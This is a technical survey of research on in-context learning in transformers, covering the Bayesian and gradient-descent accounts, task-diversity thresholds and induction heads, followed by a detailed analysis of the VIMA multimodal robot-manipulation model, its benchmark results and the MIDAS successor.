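The last factor is the probability of each task given the context. It starts at the prior, which is how common the task was in training, and rises or falls depending on how well the task fits the examples.

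Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that language models learn in context without being trained specifically to do so. To continue a document well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. Short biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" is unusual because biographies don't normally jump from one person to the next like this. But if the model infers that the examples all come from biographies, "Polish" is the likely continuation.

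Xie and colleagues proved that in-context learning works in a simplified world where each document comes from one of many hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each. As the number of examples grows, the model's average over possible processes concentrates on the right one and its prediction becomes the best possible, even though the prompt is formatted unlike the training documents. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly, that the right process is distinct enough from the others, and that it was among those in training. Mao and colleagues therefore classify this account as skill recognition.

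Recognition of this kind needs few examples. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later result for data from a mixture of $N$ sources. The error is at most $\log(N)$ divided by the context length, so raising $N$ from a thousand to a million only doubles the bound.

Averaging over the training tasks fails when the right task is not among them. Suppose a model was trained only on the lines $y = x$ and $y = 2.5x$, equally often and with noise of variance 1 in the outputs, and is then given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). The squared errors add up to 5 for the first line and 1.25 for the second. Each line's weight in the average is proportional to $e^{-\text{error}/2}$, which gives 13% and 87%. The average slope is 2.30, and the prediction at $x = 3$ is 6.9. More pairs from $y = 2x$ push the steeper line's weight towards 100% and the prediction towards 7.5, further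 from the correct answer of 6.

Large language models don't fully behave like ideal Bayesian predictors either. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested this using the martingale property. If a predictor gives heads a 60% chance, then guesses the next toss and updates on that guess, its estimate should still be 60% on average, because the guess contains no new information. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports that the earlier paper found language models violate this property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy whenever the order of the data does not matter. The sensitivity to example order that Li and colleagues measured also suggests that these models are not fully Bayesian.

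### A threshold in task diversity

Regression allows a direct test of the Bayesian account because researchers can choose exactly which tasks go into training. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a fixed set of $M$ linear functions of eight variables, with noisy outputs and up to 16 examples per sequence. They compared the transformers' predictions with those from averaging over the $M$ training functions, as in the example with two lines, which is the best possible method on tasks from training, and with those from ridge regression, which is best for functions drawn from the full range of possible functions.

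With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer's predictions matched the average over those functions, so it did very well on them and badly on new ones. With more training functions, its predictions moved away from that average and towards ridge regression. At 32,768, it did about as well as ridge regression on new functions, while the average over the training functions still did much worse on them.

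Raventós and colleagues place the threshold, where the effect of more training reverses, between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below it, training on more sequences from the same functions made the transformer behave more like the average over those functions, and so do worse on new tasks, while above it the extra training made the transformer behave more like ridge regression. But the ability to learn new tasks improves gradually as the number of functions grows, which is why Garg's network could already do well with 10,000.

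The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of variables doubled, from eight to 16 to 32. This increase is modest compared with the exponential growth in the space of possible functions. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 functions. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, also lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate. Robot developers face a similar choice between recording more tasks and recording more examples of each.

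These results rule out the simplest Bayesian account, in which the prior is the list of training tasks. Above the threshold, the transformer lost some accuracy on its training tasks but could solve new ones. Raventós and colleagues also built an average in which each training function was blurred by the best possible amount, and the transformer did better than this average on new tasks. So blurring together thousands of functions it couldn't tell apart can't be the whole explanation.

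A broader Bayesian account still fits, because ridge regression is the ideal prediction for a bell-shaped prior over all functions. In the example with two lines, such a prior with variance 1 gives $\lambda = 1$ and a prediction of 5.0 after two pairs, and more pairs move it towards 6. The remaining question is why a network that has seen only a finite list of tasks behaves as if it had this wider prior. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) offers part of a theory. In a simplified model, diverse tasks let a network succeed on tasks that had zero probability in training. They also speed up training, because the network first learns what the tasks share and then quickly learns the differences. Experiments with GPT-2-type transformers agreed with both results.

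### Data that favour the context, and abilities that fade

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues looked for the features of natural data that lead a transformer to use its context without special training. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence contained eight labelled drawings, then a ninth for the network to label. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the labels or look for the same character earlier in the sequence. To test whether the network used the context, they showed it new characters with randomly assigned labels.

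The network used its context more when a sequence contained several drawings of the same character, and when training included many characters that each appeared rarely. Giving a character several possible labels, or more varied drawings, also helped. All of these changes make memorising harder or less useful, and they usually weakened the network's memory for labels. The network could both use its context and remember labels when a few characters were common and most were rare, in about the same proportions as words in natural language.

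Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, did not learn to use the context on this data. But Xie and colleagues found in-context learning in recurrent networks trained on their artificial text, so the transformer's advantage depends on the data.

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps, but Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. The network's accuracy on randomly relabelled characters rose, peaked and then fell, while its training error kept decreasing. It was gradually replacing its use of the context with memorised labels, even though the context always contained the answer. Deeper networks also lost the ability to learn from context. Training on more characters slowed this decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

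Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) report in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that in-context learning gives way to a hybrid strategy, which relies on memorised labels but still uses the context. The two strategies share some internal circuits. In their experiments, in-context learning could not emerge quickly by itself and depended on the slow development of the hybrid strategy that later replaced it.

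In-context learning fades only if the network has something it can memorise. In the main experiments of *Softmax ≥ Linear*, each context had its own labelling rule, for a total of over 400 million, far too many to store in the weights. Raventós and colleagues found the same pattern in regression. When the number of training functions was below the threshold, small transformers first approached ridge regression and then moved back towards the training functions. Above it, they kept approaching ridge regression, even when training lasted four times as long. A robot policy trained for a long time on a fixed set of tasks might also come to ignore its demonstration, though none of these experiments involved a robot.

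Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the fading. They treat a transformer's prediction as a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the task is one of those seen in training, while the generalising predictor assumes that it could be any task from the range those were drawn from. Each predictor's weight depends on how well it fits the training data and how complex it is. The memorising predictor fits better, but it becomes more complex with every added task. Early in training, the generalising predictor has more weight because it is simpler. As data accumulate, fit matters more, and the memorising predictor eventually gains the greater weight. Adding tasks delays this shift, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks.

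This model, with three adjustable numbers, predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training on linear regression, classification and a game of guessing which balls an urn contains, without access to their weights. It is the best Bayesian reply to Raventós and colleagues so far. But the researchers chose both predictors in advance, knowing where the tasks came from, and nobody can write down the generalising predictor for ordinary text in this way. The model also does not describe the computation inside the network.

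### Circuits inside language models

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "red right, blue left, red". At each position, a head in an early layer records which token came just before, so the position of "right" stores that "red" preceded it. When "red" comes up again, a head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and makes "right" more likely as the next token. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

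As Garg and colleagues recount, Olsson and colleagues saw a language model's in-context learning jump partway through training and attributed the jump to the formation of induction heads. Their definition of in-context learning covers any improvement in predictions as the prompt gets longer, so their finding is weaker evidence about learning a task from demonstrations.

Von Oswald and colleagues found a similar copying step in regression. Their simplest construction needs each input and its output in a single token. When they put the two in separate tokens, a trained two-layer network matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. Just before its performance improved, its first layer began to combine each token with the next one. Apparently, the first layer paired inputs with outputs and the second performed the gradient descent step. Induction heads and gradient descent may therefore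 share part of their mechanism.

Function vectors provide evidence of how a language model represents a whole task. Todd and colleagues recorded the outputs of certain attention heads while a model processed examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, and combined them into one vector. When they added this vector to the model's activations on a new word, with no examples in the prompt, the model tended to give the word's opposite. Mao and colleagues connect this work with the hidden concepts in Xie's theory, since the vector captures essential information about the task. Todd's experiment is stronger evidence than a probe, because adding the vector changes the model's output. But the model had already learned about opposites in training, so the experiment demonstrates task recognition and doesn't show how a model represents a new rule.

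### From toy regression to large models

Mao and colleagues warn that conclusions from such small transformers may not carry over to larger models. GPT-3 has about 18,000 times as many weights as Garg's network. The regression networks were also trained to learn from examples in every sequence, whereas a language model is trained to predict ordinary text. Linear functions are much simpler than most tasks people give a language model. Garg and colleagues themselves say it is an open question how far large language models learn this way.

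The experiments show that an ordinary transformer with standard training can acquire a learning procedure and apply it to functions it has never seen, so fixed weights can do more than retrieve stored answers. GPT-5's success with altered arithmetic in O'Brien and colleagues' tests suggests that large models can do something similar, but those tests measured only answers and could not identify the procedure that produced them.

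Some of this work gets closer to real models. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that if ordinary network layers transform the inputs before attention, gradient descent on a linear model can fit curves such as sine waves. Singh and colleagues saw in-context learning fade in small transformers trained on word representations from Meta's LLaMA language models, as it had in those trained on drawings. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Dherin and colleagues that relates the effect of a context on a transformer block to a small, temporary change in the block's weights. The stored weights don't change, but the block responds to the query as if they had.

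Agarwal, Dalal and Misra have similarly extended the Bayesian account. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes their "Bayesian wind tunnels", in which they compared small transformers' predictions with exactly calculated Bayesian ones. It also cautions that Xie and colleagues' theorem does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts.

*Beyond the Black Box*, from January 2026, still calls the mechanism of in-context learning an open question. The gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts can both be true, because one describes a computation and the other describes the best prediction. For example, a transformer that uses gradient descent to reach the ridge-regression answer would fit both.

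The threshold is the hardest result to apply to language. Raventós and colleagues could count their training functions, but they point out that it is unclear how to divide a large text corpus into tasks or measure their diversity. Tasks are easier to count in robot data, because developers often record it one task at a time.

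## VIMA's design: robot tasks written as prompts of words and images

VIMA is a transformer that controls a simulated robot arm. Previously, robots that followed written instructions, copied demonstrations or matched goal photographs needed different networks, training objectives and data. In *VIMA*, Jiang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed writing all these tasks in one format so that a single model could learn them. They generated all the training data from 13 task templates, with 50,000 recordings for each.

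In this format, a prompt is an ordered list

$$\mathcal{P} = [x_1, x_2, \dots, x_l],$$

where each element is either text or an image. A goal photograph is one image in the list, and a video demonstration is a run of frames. A picture next to an unfamiliar word defines it, and a picture of a line can mark a limit that the robot must respect. In the earlier notation, $\mathcal{P}$ is the task information $C$.

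Jiang and colleagues wrote 17 templates in six categories and kept four of the templates out of training. In the examples below, square brackets stand for pictures.

| Category | Example of a prompt | Tasks | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple manipulation | Put the [object] into the [object] | 01–03 | none |
| Visual goals | Rearrange to this [scene] | 04–05 | none |
| New concepts | This is a blicket [object]. This is a zup [object]. Put a zup into a blicket. | 06–09 | 08 |
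| Video imitation | Follow this motion for [object]: [frame] … [frame] | 10–11 | 10 |
| Visual constraints | Sweep all [object] into [region] without exceeding [line] | 12–13 | 13 |
| Visual reasoning | Put all objects with the same texture as [object] into it | 14–17 | 14 |

A simulator turns each template into thousands of specific tasks by filling the slots with different objects and textures.

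### From the prompt to a movement

An example prompt is "This is a blicket [green bowl]. This is a zup [red block]. Put a zup into a blicket." A green bowl, a red block and a few other objects are on the table.

VIMA first converts the prompt into tokens. It splits the words using the tokenizer of T5, a language model pretrained on text, and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. It shrinks each picture to 32 by 32 pixels and passes it through a small transformer for images. The picture also becomes a list of 768 numbers, so it can go in the same sequence as the words.

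Every camera image and some prompt images show a whole table. In these images, a separate object detector, Mask R-CNN, draws a box around each object. VIMA represents each object as one token, which combines the cropped picture with the box's position and size. Suppose a camera image is 256 pixels wide and 128 high, and the red block fills a 32-pixel square centred 64 pixels from the left and 96 from the top. The box is then (0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.125). These numbers are the centre's horizontal and vertical coordinates, the box's height and its width, as fractions of the image's dimensions. The detector also predicts each object's name, but VIMA doesn't use it.

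T5's encoder then processes the whole prompt. Its attention layers can combine the token for "zup" with the picture of the red block beside it. Jiang and colleagues trained only the last two layers of T5, to preserve what it had learned from text. They also added a small network that adapts the picture tokens to T5.

The part of VIMA that chooses actions, the controller, starts from the history $\mathcal{H}$ of observations and past actions. Two cameras, one in front of the table and one above it, provide the images at each step, which typically yield three to eight object tokens. The controller also receives a signal for the tool on the arm, either a suction cup or a spatula. It consults the prompt through cross-attention:

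$$\mathcal{H}' = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\mathcal{H}}K_{\mathcal{P}}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\mathcal{P}}.$$

This is ordinary attention, except that the queries come from the history and the keys and values come from the prompt. In the example, the controller has to match the red block on the table with the zup in the prompt. A query from the history could do this by scoring highly against the key for "zup" or for the picture next to it. The controller has to learn to make such a match during training. After each cross-attention layer, a self-attention layer relates the steps of the history to one another. The largest controller, with 200 million weights, has 11 of these pairs of layers.

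Gato puts the prompt and the history in one sequence instead. With 30 prompt tokens and 20 history tokens, each of its layers would score up to 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of tokens, while a cross-attention layer and a self-attention layer in VIMA together score up to 20 × 30 + 20 × 20 = 1,000. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that cross-attention helps the controller focus on the prompt at every step.

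The controller outputs a pair of poses. In a pick-and-place, the suction cup picks up an object at the first pose and releases it at the second. In a push, the poses are the start and end of the spatula's stroke. Each pose has two coordinates and a rotation, and VIMA represents the rotation with four numbers (a quaternion). For instance, a turn of 60° about the vertical axis is represented by 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.87.

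An action therefore consists of 12 numbers, and the controller picks each one from a fixed set of bins. It divides the half-metre side of the table into 50 bins and the one-metre side into 100, so each bin is a centimetre wide. Each rotation number has 50 bins.

The simulator carries out the whole movement between the two poses. Putting the red block in the bowl takes a single action, whereas Gato's block-stacking episodes lasted 400 steps. VIMA therefore has far fewer chances to make a mistake, but it never learns how to move the arm.

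### Training on scripted experts

VIMA learns by behaviour cloning, and its experts are scripts. Jiang and colleagues call them oracles because they have information that VIMA lacks, namely the exact position of every object and the correct interpretation of the prompt. The published training set, *VIMA-Data*, contains 650,000 of their recordings. For a recording with $T$ steps, training minimises

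$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{H}),$$

where $a_t$ is the oracle's action and $\mathcal{H}$ is the history up to step $t$. VIMA predicts the 12 numbers independently, so the probability of an action is the product of 12 probabilities. If each correct bin gets a probability of 0.9, the whole action gets $0.9^{12}$, or about 0.28, and adds about 1.26 to the loss.

When two actions are equally good, predicting the numbers independently can mix parts of both. *Mastering Robot Manipulation with Multimodal Prompts through Pretraining and Multi-task Fine-tuning* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced VIMA's successor MIDAS, gives the example of a robot that may move either a heart or a cross next. Suppose each coordinate of the pick-up and drop points has an even chance of belonging to either object. If VIMA samples these four coordinates separately, they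 all belong to the same object only one time in eight. Otherwise the arm may reach for an empty spot or put an object in the wrong place. In early experiments, Jiang and colleagues had tried predicting the numbers one after another, but found it no better.

Jiang and colleagues trained VIMA only on recordings, with no practice in the simulator. They added a false object to about 5% of the observations to prepare it for the detector's mistakes. The largest experiment took about a day on machines with eight graphics processors each. vimalabs, the developers' group on GitHub, has released models in seven sizes, from 2 million to 200 million weights, not counting the 111 million in T5.

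### Words with a new meaning in every prompt

In task 07, the simulator reassigns the meanings of the nouns "dax", "blicket", "wug" and "zup" in each episode, so "zup" can be a red block in one and a green bowl in the next. The policy therefore can't rely on meanings stored in its weights and has to find them in the prompt. Pan and colleagues used new symbols in every prompt for the same reason.

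Task 06 does this with adjectives. The prompt may show a large block and a small one and state that the first "is daxer than" the second. The robot then has to pick the daxer object on the table and put it into a container. In this episode "daxer" means larger, but in another it may mean smaller, or lighter or darker in texture. The instruction's picture of the object has a neutral texture, so it doesn't reveal which one to move.

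Task 09 always uses the verb "twist", but the angle changes. Pairs of pictures show an object before and after a turn, and the robot has to turn other objects by the same angle. The angle is hard to get from VIMA's object tokens because a bounding box records position and size but not orientation, so it has to come mainly from the small cropped picture. Li and colleagues found that encoding the prompt with T5 often lost such details, and suspect this is because T5 was pretrained without images.

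The prompt supplies the meanings of the words, but VIMA learns how to use them in training, as in Garg and colleagues' regression experiments. All 50,000 recordings of task 07 follow the same procedure of finding the picture that goes with each noun and then moving one object into the other. For the adjectives, VIMA only has to choose among four meanings from its training, which is task recognition. The nouns are less clear, because the pairing of word and object can be new, although VIMA learned the rule for reading it in training.

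A policy can also get part of the answer from the scene. If a bowl is the only container on the table, the policy can choose it as the place for the zup without working out what "blicket" means. *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) tested how much models depend on the words in their prompts by replacing them with random words and keeping the pictures. A model with VIMA's combination of object tokens and cross-attention still succeeded in 56.7% of attempts at the easiest test level, down from 82.7% with the original words. These figures are averages over many tasks, so the result doesn't establish that models rely on the scene in this way in the invented-word tasks.

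### Prompts with and without demonstrations

Only three of the 17 templates contain a demonstration. Task 09 has before-and-after pictures, task 10 shows an object's motion frame by frame, and task 11 shows the order in which to stack several objects. Task 10 is held out, so only two of the 13 training tasks include demonstrations, and these two account for 100,000 of the 650,000 recordings. The other prompts specify a goal or a rule by identifying the objects to move, showing the final arrangement, defining a word or setting a limit.

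The demonstrations contain pictures but no actions, unlike those in Gato's prompts. VIMA therefore has to infer which action led from one picture to the next, which is called inverse dynamics. Its action format makes this fairly simple in task 10, where the object starts in the same place as in the first frame and has to match its pose in each later frame. If the object is at the left edge in one frame and in the middle in the next, the right action is to pick it up at the left edge and put it down in the middle. The boxes in the prompt already contain both positions. A policy that controlled the joints directly would also have to compute the movement between those positions.

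Some tasks require the robot to remember what it saw earlier. In task 17, it has to put an object into one or more containers in order and then return it to its original container. Once the object has moved, neither the prompt nor the current camera image shows which container that was, so the policy has to use its history. Tasks 05 and 16 also require the robot to remember an earlier arrangement.

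### VIMA-Bench and its four levels

Jiang and colleagues released the templates and the simulator as a benchmark, VIMA-Bench. It simulates a UR5 industrial arm at a 0.5 by 1 metre table. Each attempt counts as either a success or a failure. By default, vimalabs' *VIMA-Bench* code leaves the arm out of the camera images so that it can't block the view of an object.

The benchmark has four levels, which Jiang and colleagues describe as increasingly difficult:

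1. **New placements.** The prompt appeared word for word in training, but the objects are in new positions.
2. **New combinations.** Every object and texture appeared in training, but not in these combinations. For example, training may have included red blocks and green bowls but no green blocks.
3. **New objects.** The prompt and the table include objects and textures that were absent from training.
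4. **New tasks.** The prompt follows one of the four held-out templates.

The held-out tasks are new in different ways. Task 08 combines an invented noun with an invented adjective, and VIMA trained on each kind of word separately. In Task 14, the robot must collect objects with the same texture as a container, and a training task is the same except that it uses shape instead of texture.

In task 13, the robot has to sweep objects into a region without touching a line. The prompt is the same as in training task 12, except that "touching" replaces "exceeding". No picture or demonstration explains the difference, so the distinction has to come from T5's pretraining on text. A failure on this task would therefore reveal little about in-context learning. Task 10 is the only held-out task that requires learning from a demonstration, and an average over all four held-out tasks can hide how well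 VIMA does on it.

VIMA's task diversity depends on what counts as a task. It trained on thirteen templates, which is very few compared with the thousands of functions in Raventós and colleagues' experiments, but it trained on thousands of tasks if each assignment of words to objects counts as one.

### Limits of the design

The controller receives information only about the objects that the detector finds. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may have trouble with unfamiliar shapes or partly hidden objects. They trained theirs further on 22,741 images from the simulator and favoured versions that rarely missed an object, even if they made some false detections. Because the detector is separate, developers can replace it with a better one.

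VIMA is also limited to two kinds of action, pick-and-place and pushing. Jiang and colleagues expect that the design would need few changes to control the joints directly, but they did not test this. Parekh and colleagues found little variety in the wording of the prompts and suggest that models may learn the surface form of the sentences. They also had to fix the benchmark before using it, because the original release was not reproducible.

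VIMA was trained and tested only in simulation. In *Interleave-VLA*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) later used prompts of mixed text and images with a real robot arm. They took 210,000 recordings from existing robot datasets, replaced object names in the instructions with cropped pictures, and used the recordings to train a vision-language-action model (a robot policy built on a pretrained image-and-text model). The model was two to three times as successful with unfamiliar objects as a version that received only text. Its prompts resemble those in VIMA's simplest tasks, in which pictures identify the objects and there is no demonstration.

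## VIMA's results task by task, and what MIDAS changed

VIMA's largest model has 200 million weights. It succeeded in about 80% of attempts on the benchmark's first three levels, which use prompt templates from its training, and in 48.6% of attempts on new tasks. Jiang and colleagues compared it with three designs they adapted from earlier models and trained on the same recordings. VIMA-Gato cuts each image into patches and puts the prompt and the history in one sequence. VIMA-Flamingo condenses the patches into four tokens and reads the prompt through cross-attention. VIMA-GPT turns each image into a single token and, like VIMA-Gato, uses one sequence.

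| Success rate (%), 200 million weights | New placements | New combinations | New objects | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIMA | 81.5 | 81.5 | 78.7 | 48.6 |
| VIMA-Gato | 58.0 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 16.8 |
| VIMA-Flamingo | 47.4 | 46.0 | 40.7 | 12.1 |
| VIMA-GPT | 46.9 | 46.9 | 42.2 | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract puts VIMA's advantage on new tasks at "up to 2.9×". This number comes from the models with 20 million weights, where VIMA scored 48.8% and VIMA-Gato 12.3%. Jiang and colleagues divided the gap by the baseline's score,

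$$\frac{48.8 - 12.3}{12.3} \approx 2.97,$$

and kept one digit after the decimal point. Most readers would take "2.9×" to be the ratio of the two success rates, but that ratio is 48.8/12.3, or about 4. It also depends on the choice of baseline. VIMA-GPT did better than VIMA-Gato at this size, with 14.2%, and VIMA's score was 3.4 times as high as that. At 200 million weights, VIMA's score really was 2.9 times VIMA-Gato's, but this is a coincidence.

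The abstract's other ratio, "2.7×", comes from the same calculation. A VIMA model of 92 million weights, trained on a tenth of the recordings, scored 46.0% on new tasks. VIMA-Gato, trained on all the recordings, scored 12.2%, so VIMA's success rate was about 3.8 times as high.

### The four tasks behind the 48.6%

| Held-out task | What the prompt contains | VIMA's success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
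| 08 | An invented noun and an invented adjective, explained with pictures | 100 |
| 10 | Frames that show an object's motion | 0 |
| 13 | An instruction to sweep objects without touching a line | 0 |
| 14 | An instruction to collect objects with a container's texture | 94.5 |

VIMA was nearly perfect on two of the tasks and never succeeded on the other two. This is why model size made little difference to the average, which stayed between 47.1% and 49.6% from 4 million weights to 200 million. Only the 2-million-weight model did much worse (25.7%), because it succeeded in 6.5% of attempts at task 08.

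VIMA's perfect score on task 08 shows that it can combine two procedures from its training in a template it has never seen, which is a form of generalisation. But the task did not require VIMA to learn a new procedure from the prompt. Task 14 is an even weaker test of that ability, because its prompt states the rule in words and contains no worked example.

Task 10 is the most informative of the four because it is the only one with a demonstration. VIMA scored zero on it at all seven sizes, and no baseline scored above 2% at any size. So these results are no evidence that VIMA can learn a new task from a demonstration. They also don't show which step went wrong, because the benchmark gives no partial credit. A policy that ignored the frames would get the same score as one that followed them slightly inaccurately.

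The zero on task 13 is weak evidence about in-context learning, because the task's prompt contains no demonstration. *LLaRA* (2024), a paper on turning vision-language models into robot policies, also reports that the training set wrongly records the spatula's rotation as zero in every sweeping task. The original VIMA model appears to have had the correct rotations, so the error mainly affects models that other groups train on the released data.

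Some later papers leave out the new-task level. *LLaRA* and *Towards Fast, Memory-based and Data-Efficient Vision-Language Policy* (2025) do so because of the spatula fault, and *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) does so because the level does not apply to many of the tasks. Their comparisons therefore cover new placements, combinations and objects, but not new tasks.

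### Invented words, angles and stacking orders

Four of the training tasks also show how well VIMA uses information that changes with every prompt. It scored 100%, 100% and 99% on the first three levels with invented nouns (task 07), and 100% on all three with invented adjectives (task 06). These scores suggest that VIMA can connect a new word to a picture and act on the connection, using a rule for reading such prompts that it learned in training. With the same training, the baselines scored 45% to 75%. The tasks are no longer hard for newer systems. *MALLVI* (2026), which describes a framework of several cooperating agents, reports 95% with adjectives, 100% with nouns and 90% with both.

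Task 09 defines "twist" by showing objects before and after a turn. VIMA scored 18.0%, 17.5% and 17.5%, even though it had trained on 50,000 recordings of this task. In task 03, where the prompt gives the angle as a number, it scored at least 99.5%. VIMA could therefore turn objects accurately but had trouble inferring the angle from the pictures. Task 03 uses five angles, from 30° to 150°. If task 09 uses the same five, a policy that found the right objects and guessed the angle would succeed about 20% of the time, so VIMA may not have used the examples.

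VIMA did much better at stacking objects in a demonstrated order (task 11), with 77.0%, 77.0% and 90.5%. The order varies between episodes, so the policy has to get it from the frames or from some other clue. These scores are the best evidence that VIMA follows demonstrations, but it had seen this kind of demonstration in training. VIMA-GPT, which compresses each image into one token, scored the same 77.0% on the first level and 82.0% with new objects, so VIMA's design was not the reason for its success.

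VIMA scored between zero and 90.5% on the three demonstration tasks. Of the two it had trained on, it did well on one and badly on the other, and it failed completely on the new one.

### Scrambled prompts and missing prompts

Jiang and colleagues also tested VIMA with damaged prompts. Replacing random words with an "unknown" marker lowered its scores by about 2% or less. Swapping words at random, which can change the meaning of the task, lowered them by 4% to 7%. These percentages are relative to the original scores. On new tasks, for example, swapping words lowered the score from 48.6% to 45.3%.

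The VIMA paper attributes this robustness to missing and swapped words to the pretrained T5. That is plausible for missing words, because a language model can often fill a gap. It is less convincing for swapped words, since a policy that depends on the meaning of a sentence ought to fail when the meaning changes. Another explanation is task recognition. VIMA trained on only 13 templates, and a few words and the arrangement of the pictures may be enough to identify the template. Language models that lose little accuracy when their examples have random labels may be doing something similar. The policy may also often be able to infer what to do from the table alone.

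Parekh and colleagues found strong evidence for the third explanation when they retrained a model with VIMA's design. With the whole instruction removed, including the pictures, the model still succeeded in 52.4% of attempts on the first level and 33.0% on new tasks. Part of this success came from having time to try again. When they counted any mistake as a failure, the scores fell to 45.2% and 27.4%, still far too high for a policy with no information about its task.

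The order of the object tokens was one thing that helped the policy. In each observation, the container came first, the object to be moved second, and the irrelevant objects last. A policy that always put the second object into the first would solve "put the red block into the green bowl" without reading the prompt, and would do just as well if the prompt used made-up names such as "zup" and "blicket". When Parekh and colleagues shuffled the order at test time, success on the first level fell from 82.7% to 40.9%. When they also shuffled it in training, success on the first level recovered to 59.7%, but success on new tasks was only 14.4%, compared with 48.0% for the unshuffled version.

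This result makes it harder to read VIMA's 48.6% as a measure of understanding prompts. It does not apply directly to VIMA, because Parekh and colleagues took the objects from the simulator's records, whereas VIMA used a detector, which may list them in a different order. But anyone who trains on this benchmark with the simulator's records should shuffle the objects first.

The results of the tests with extra objects also differ. In Jiang and colleagues' test, adding one irrelevant object to each scene lowered VIMA's score on the first level by three points. When Parekh and colleagues added objects that resembled the target in shape or texture, success without mistakes fell from 70.3% to 53.8%.

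### Object tokens or cross-attention

VIMA differs from VIMA-Gato mainly in that it represents a scene as objects and processes the prompt through cross-attention. Jiang and colleagues tested how much cross-attention contributes by building a version that kept the object tokens but put the prompt and the history in one sequence. The two versions did about equally well overall in larger models, but cross-attention did better in small ones. They also report that cross-attention had an advantage on new tasks.

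The advantage on new tasks did not appear in later reruns. Li and colleagues, who developed MIDAS, retrained both versions at 92 million weights each, using perfect object outlines from the simulator. In their main comparison, both scored 49.6% on new tasks, and on the first level VIMA scored 87.2% and the single-sequence version 87.5%. On new tasks, Parekh and colleagues got 48.6% with cross-attention and 49.2% without it. With new objects, the single-sequence version scored higher, 77.1% to 72.3%.

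Object tokens matter far more. When Parekh and colleagues replaced them with image patches in their rerun, the new-task score fell to 13.9% with cross-attention and 23.4% without it. So most of VIMA's advantage over VIMA-Gato probably comes from representing the table as a list of objects.

The claim about small models is harder to judge, because Li and colleagues compared the two versions only at 92 million weights. They also trained a single-sequence model with 2 million weights, which scored 43.5% on new tasks without special pretraining, well above the smallest VIMA's 25.7%. But that model also differed from VIMA in how it encoded the prompt and predicted actions.

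Results on individual tasks vary a lot between reruns. At 92 million weights, VIMA scored 40.5% on task 16 in the original paper and 88.0% in Li and colleagues' version. Its score on task 10 stayed at zero, and the single-sequence version also scored zero there.

### MIDAS turns every recording into a demonstration

To follow a series of pictures, a policy has to infer the actions between them (inverse dynamics). VIMA's training provides little practice at this because, in most tasks, neither the prompt nor the history includes a picture of the result of the action the policy must predict.

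MIDAS, which Li and colleagues released in 2023 and published in 2024, adds a stage of pretraining to fill this gap. It discards the original prompt of each recording and writes a new one from the recording's own images. If the recording contains $T$ actions and the images $o_1, \dots, o_{T+1}$, the new prompt is

$$C = (\text{“Follow this motion:”},\ o_1,\ o_2,\ \dots,\ o_{T+1}),$$

and the policy learns to predict the recorded actions by behaviour cloning, as VIMA does.

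A recording made for the prompt "Put the red block into the green bowl" can be reused with the prompt "Follow this motion:" followed by a picture of the table with the block outside the bowl and another with the block inside it. The correct action stays the same, but the policy now has to infer it from the difference between the pictures. Any recording can supply a prompt like this, so the method needs no new data.

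Li and colleagues pretrained the policy this way for about 103,000 steps, then trained it on the original prompts for about 52,000 more. They call the second stage fine-tuning, but it covers all the training tasks at once, and the weights stay fixed during testing.

MIDAS also changes the network in two ways. First, a new connection carries each picture token around T5 and adds it to T5's output, so that visual details lost inside the language model remain available. Second, MIDAS predicts the numbers in an action one after another, each depending on the earlier ones. Once it has chosen the heart's horizontal position for the pick-up, it can choose the heart's vertical position too, instead of the cross's. Only six of the 12 numbers vary in this benchmark, so MIDAS predicts just those six.

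| Success rate (%) | VIMA, retrained | MIDAS without pretraining | MIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05: rearrange, then restore | 65.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 |
| 09: twist | 13.5 | 20.5 | 100 |
| 11: stack in order | 96.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 17: move through containers, then restore | 77.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 |
| 10: follow a motion (held out) | 0 | 0 | 41.0 |
| Average, new placements | 87.2 | 91.6 | 97.8 |
| Average, new tasks | 49.6 | 49.1 | 59.1 |

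All models in this table have 92 million weights. The single-task rows show results for new placements, except task 10, which belongs to the new-task level.

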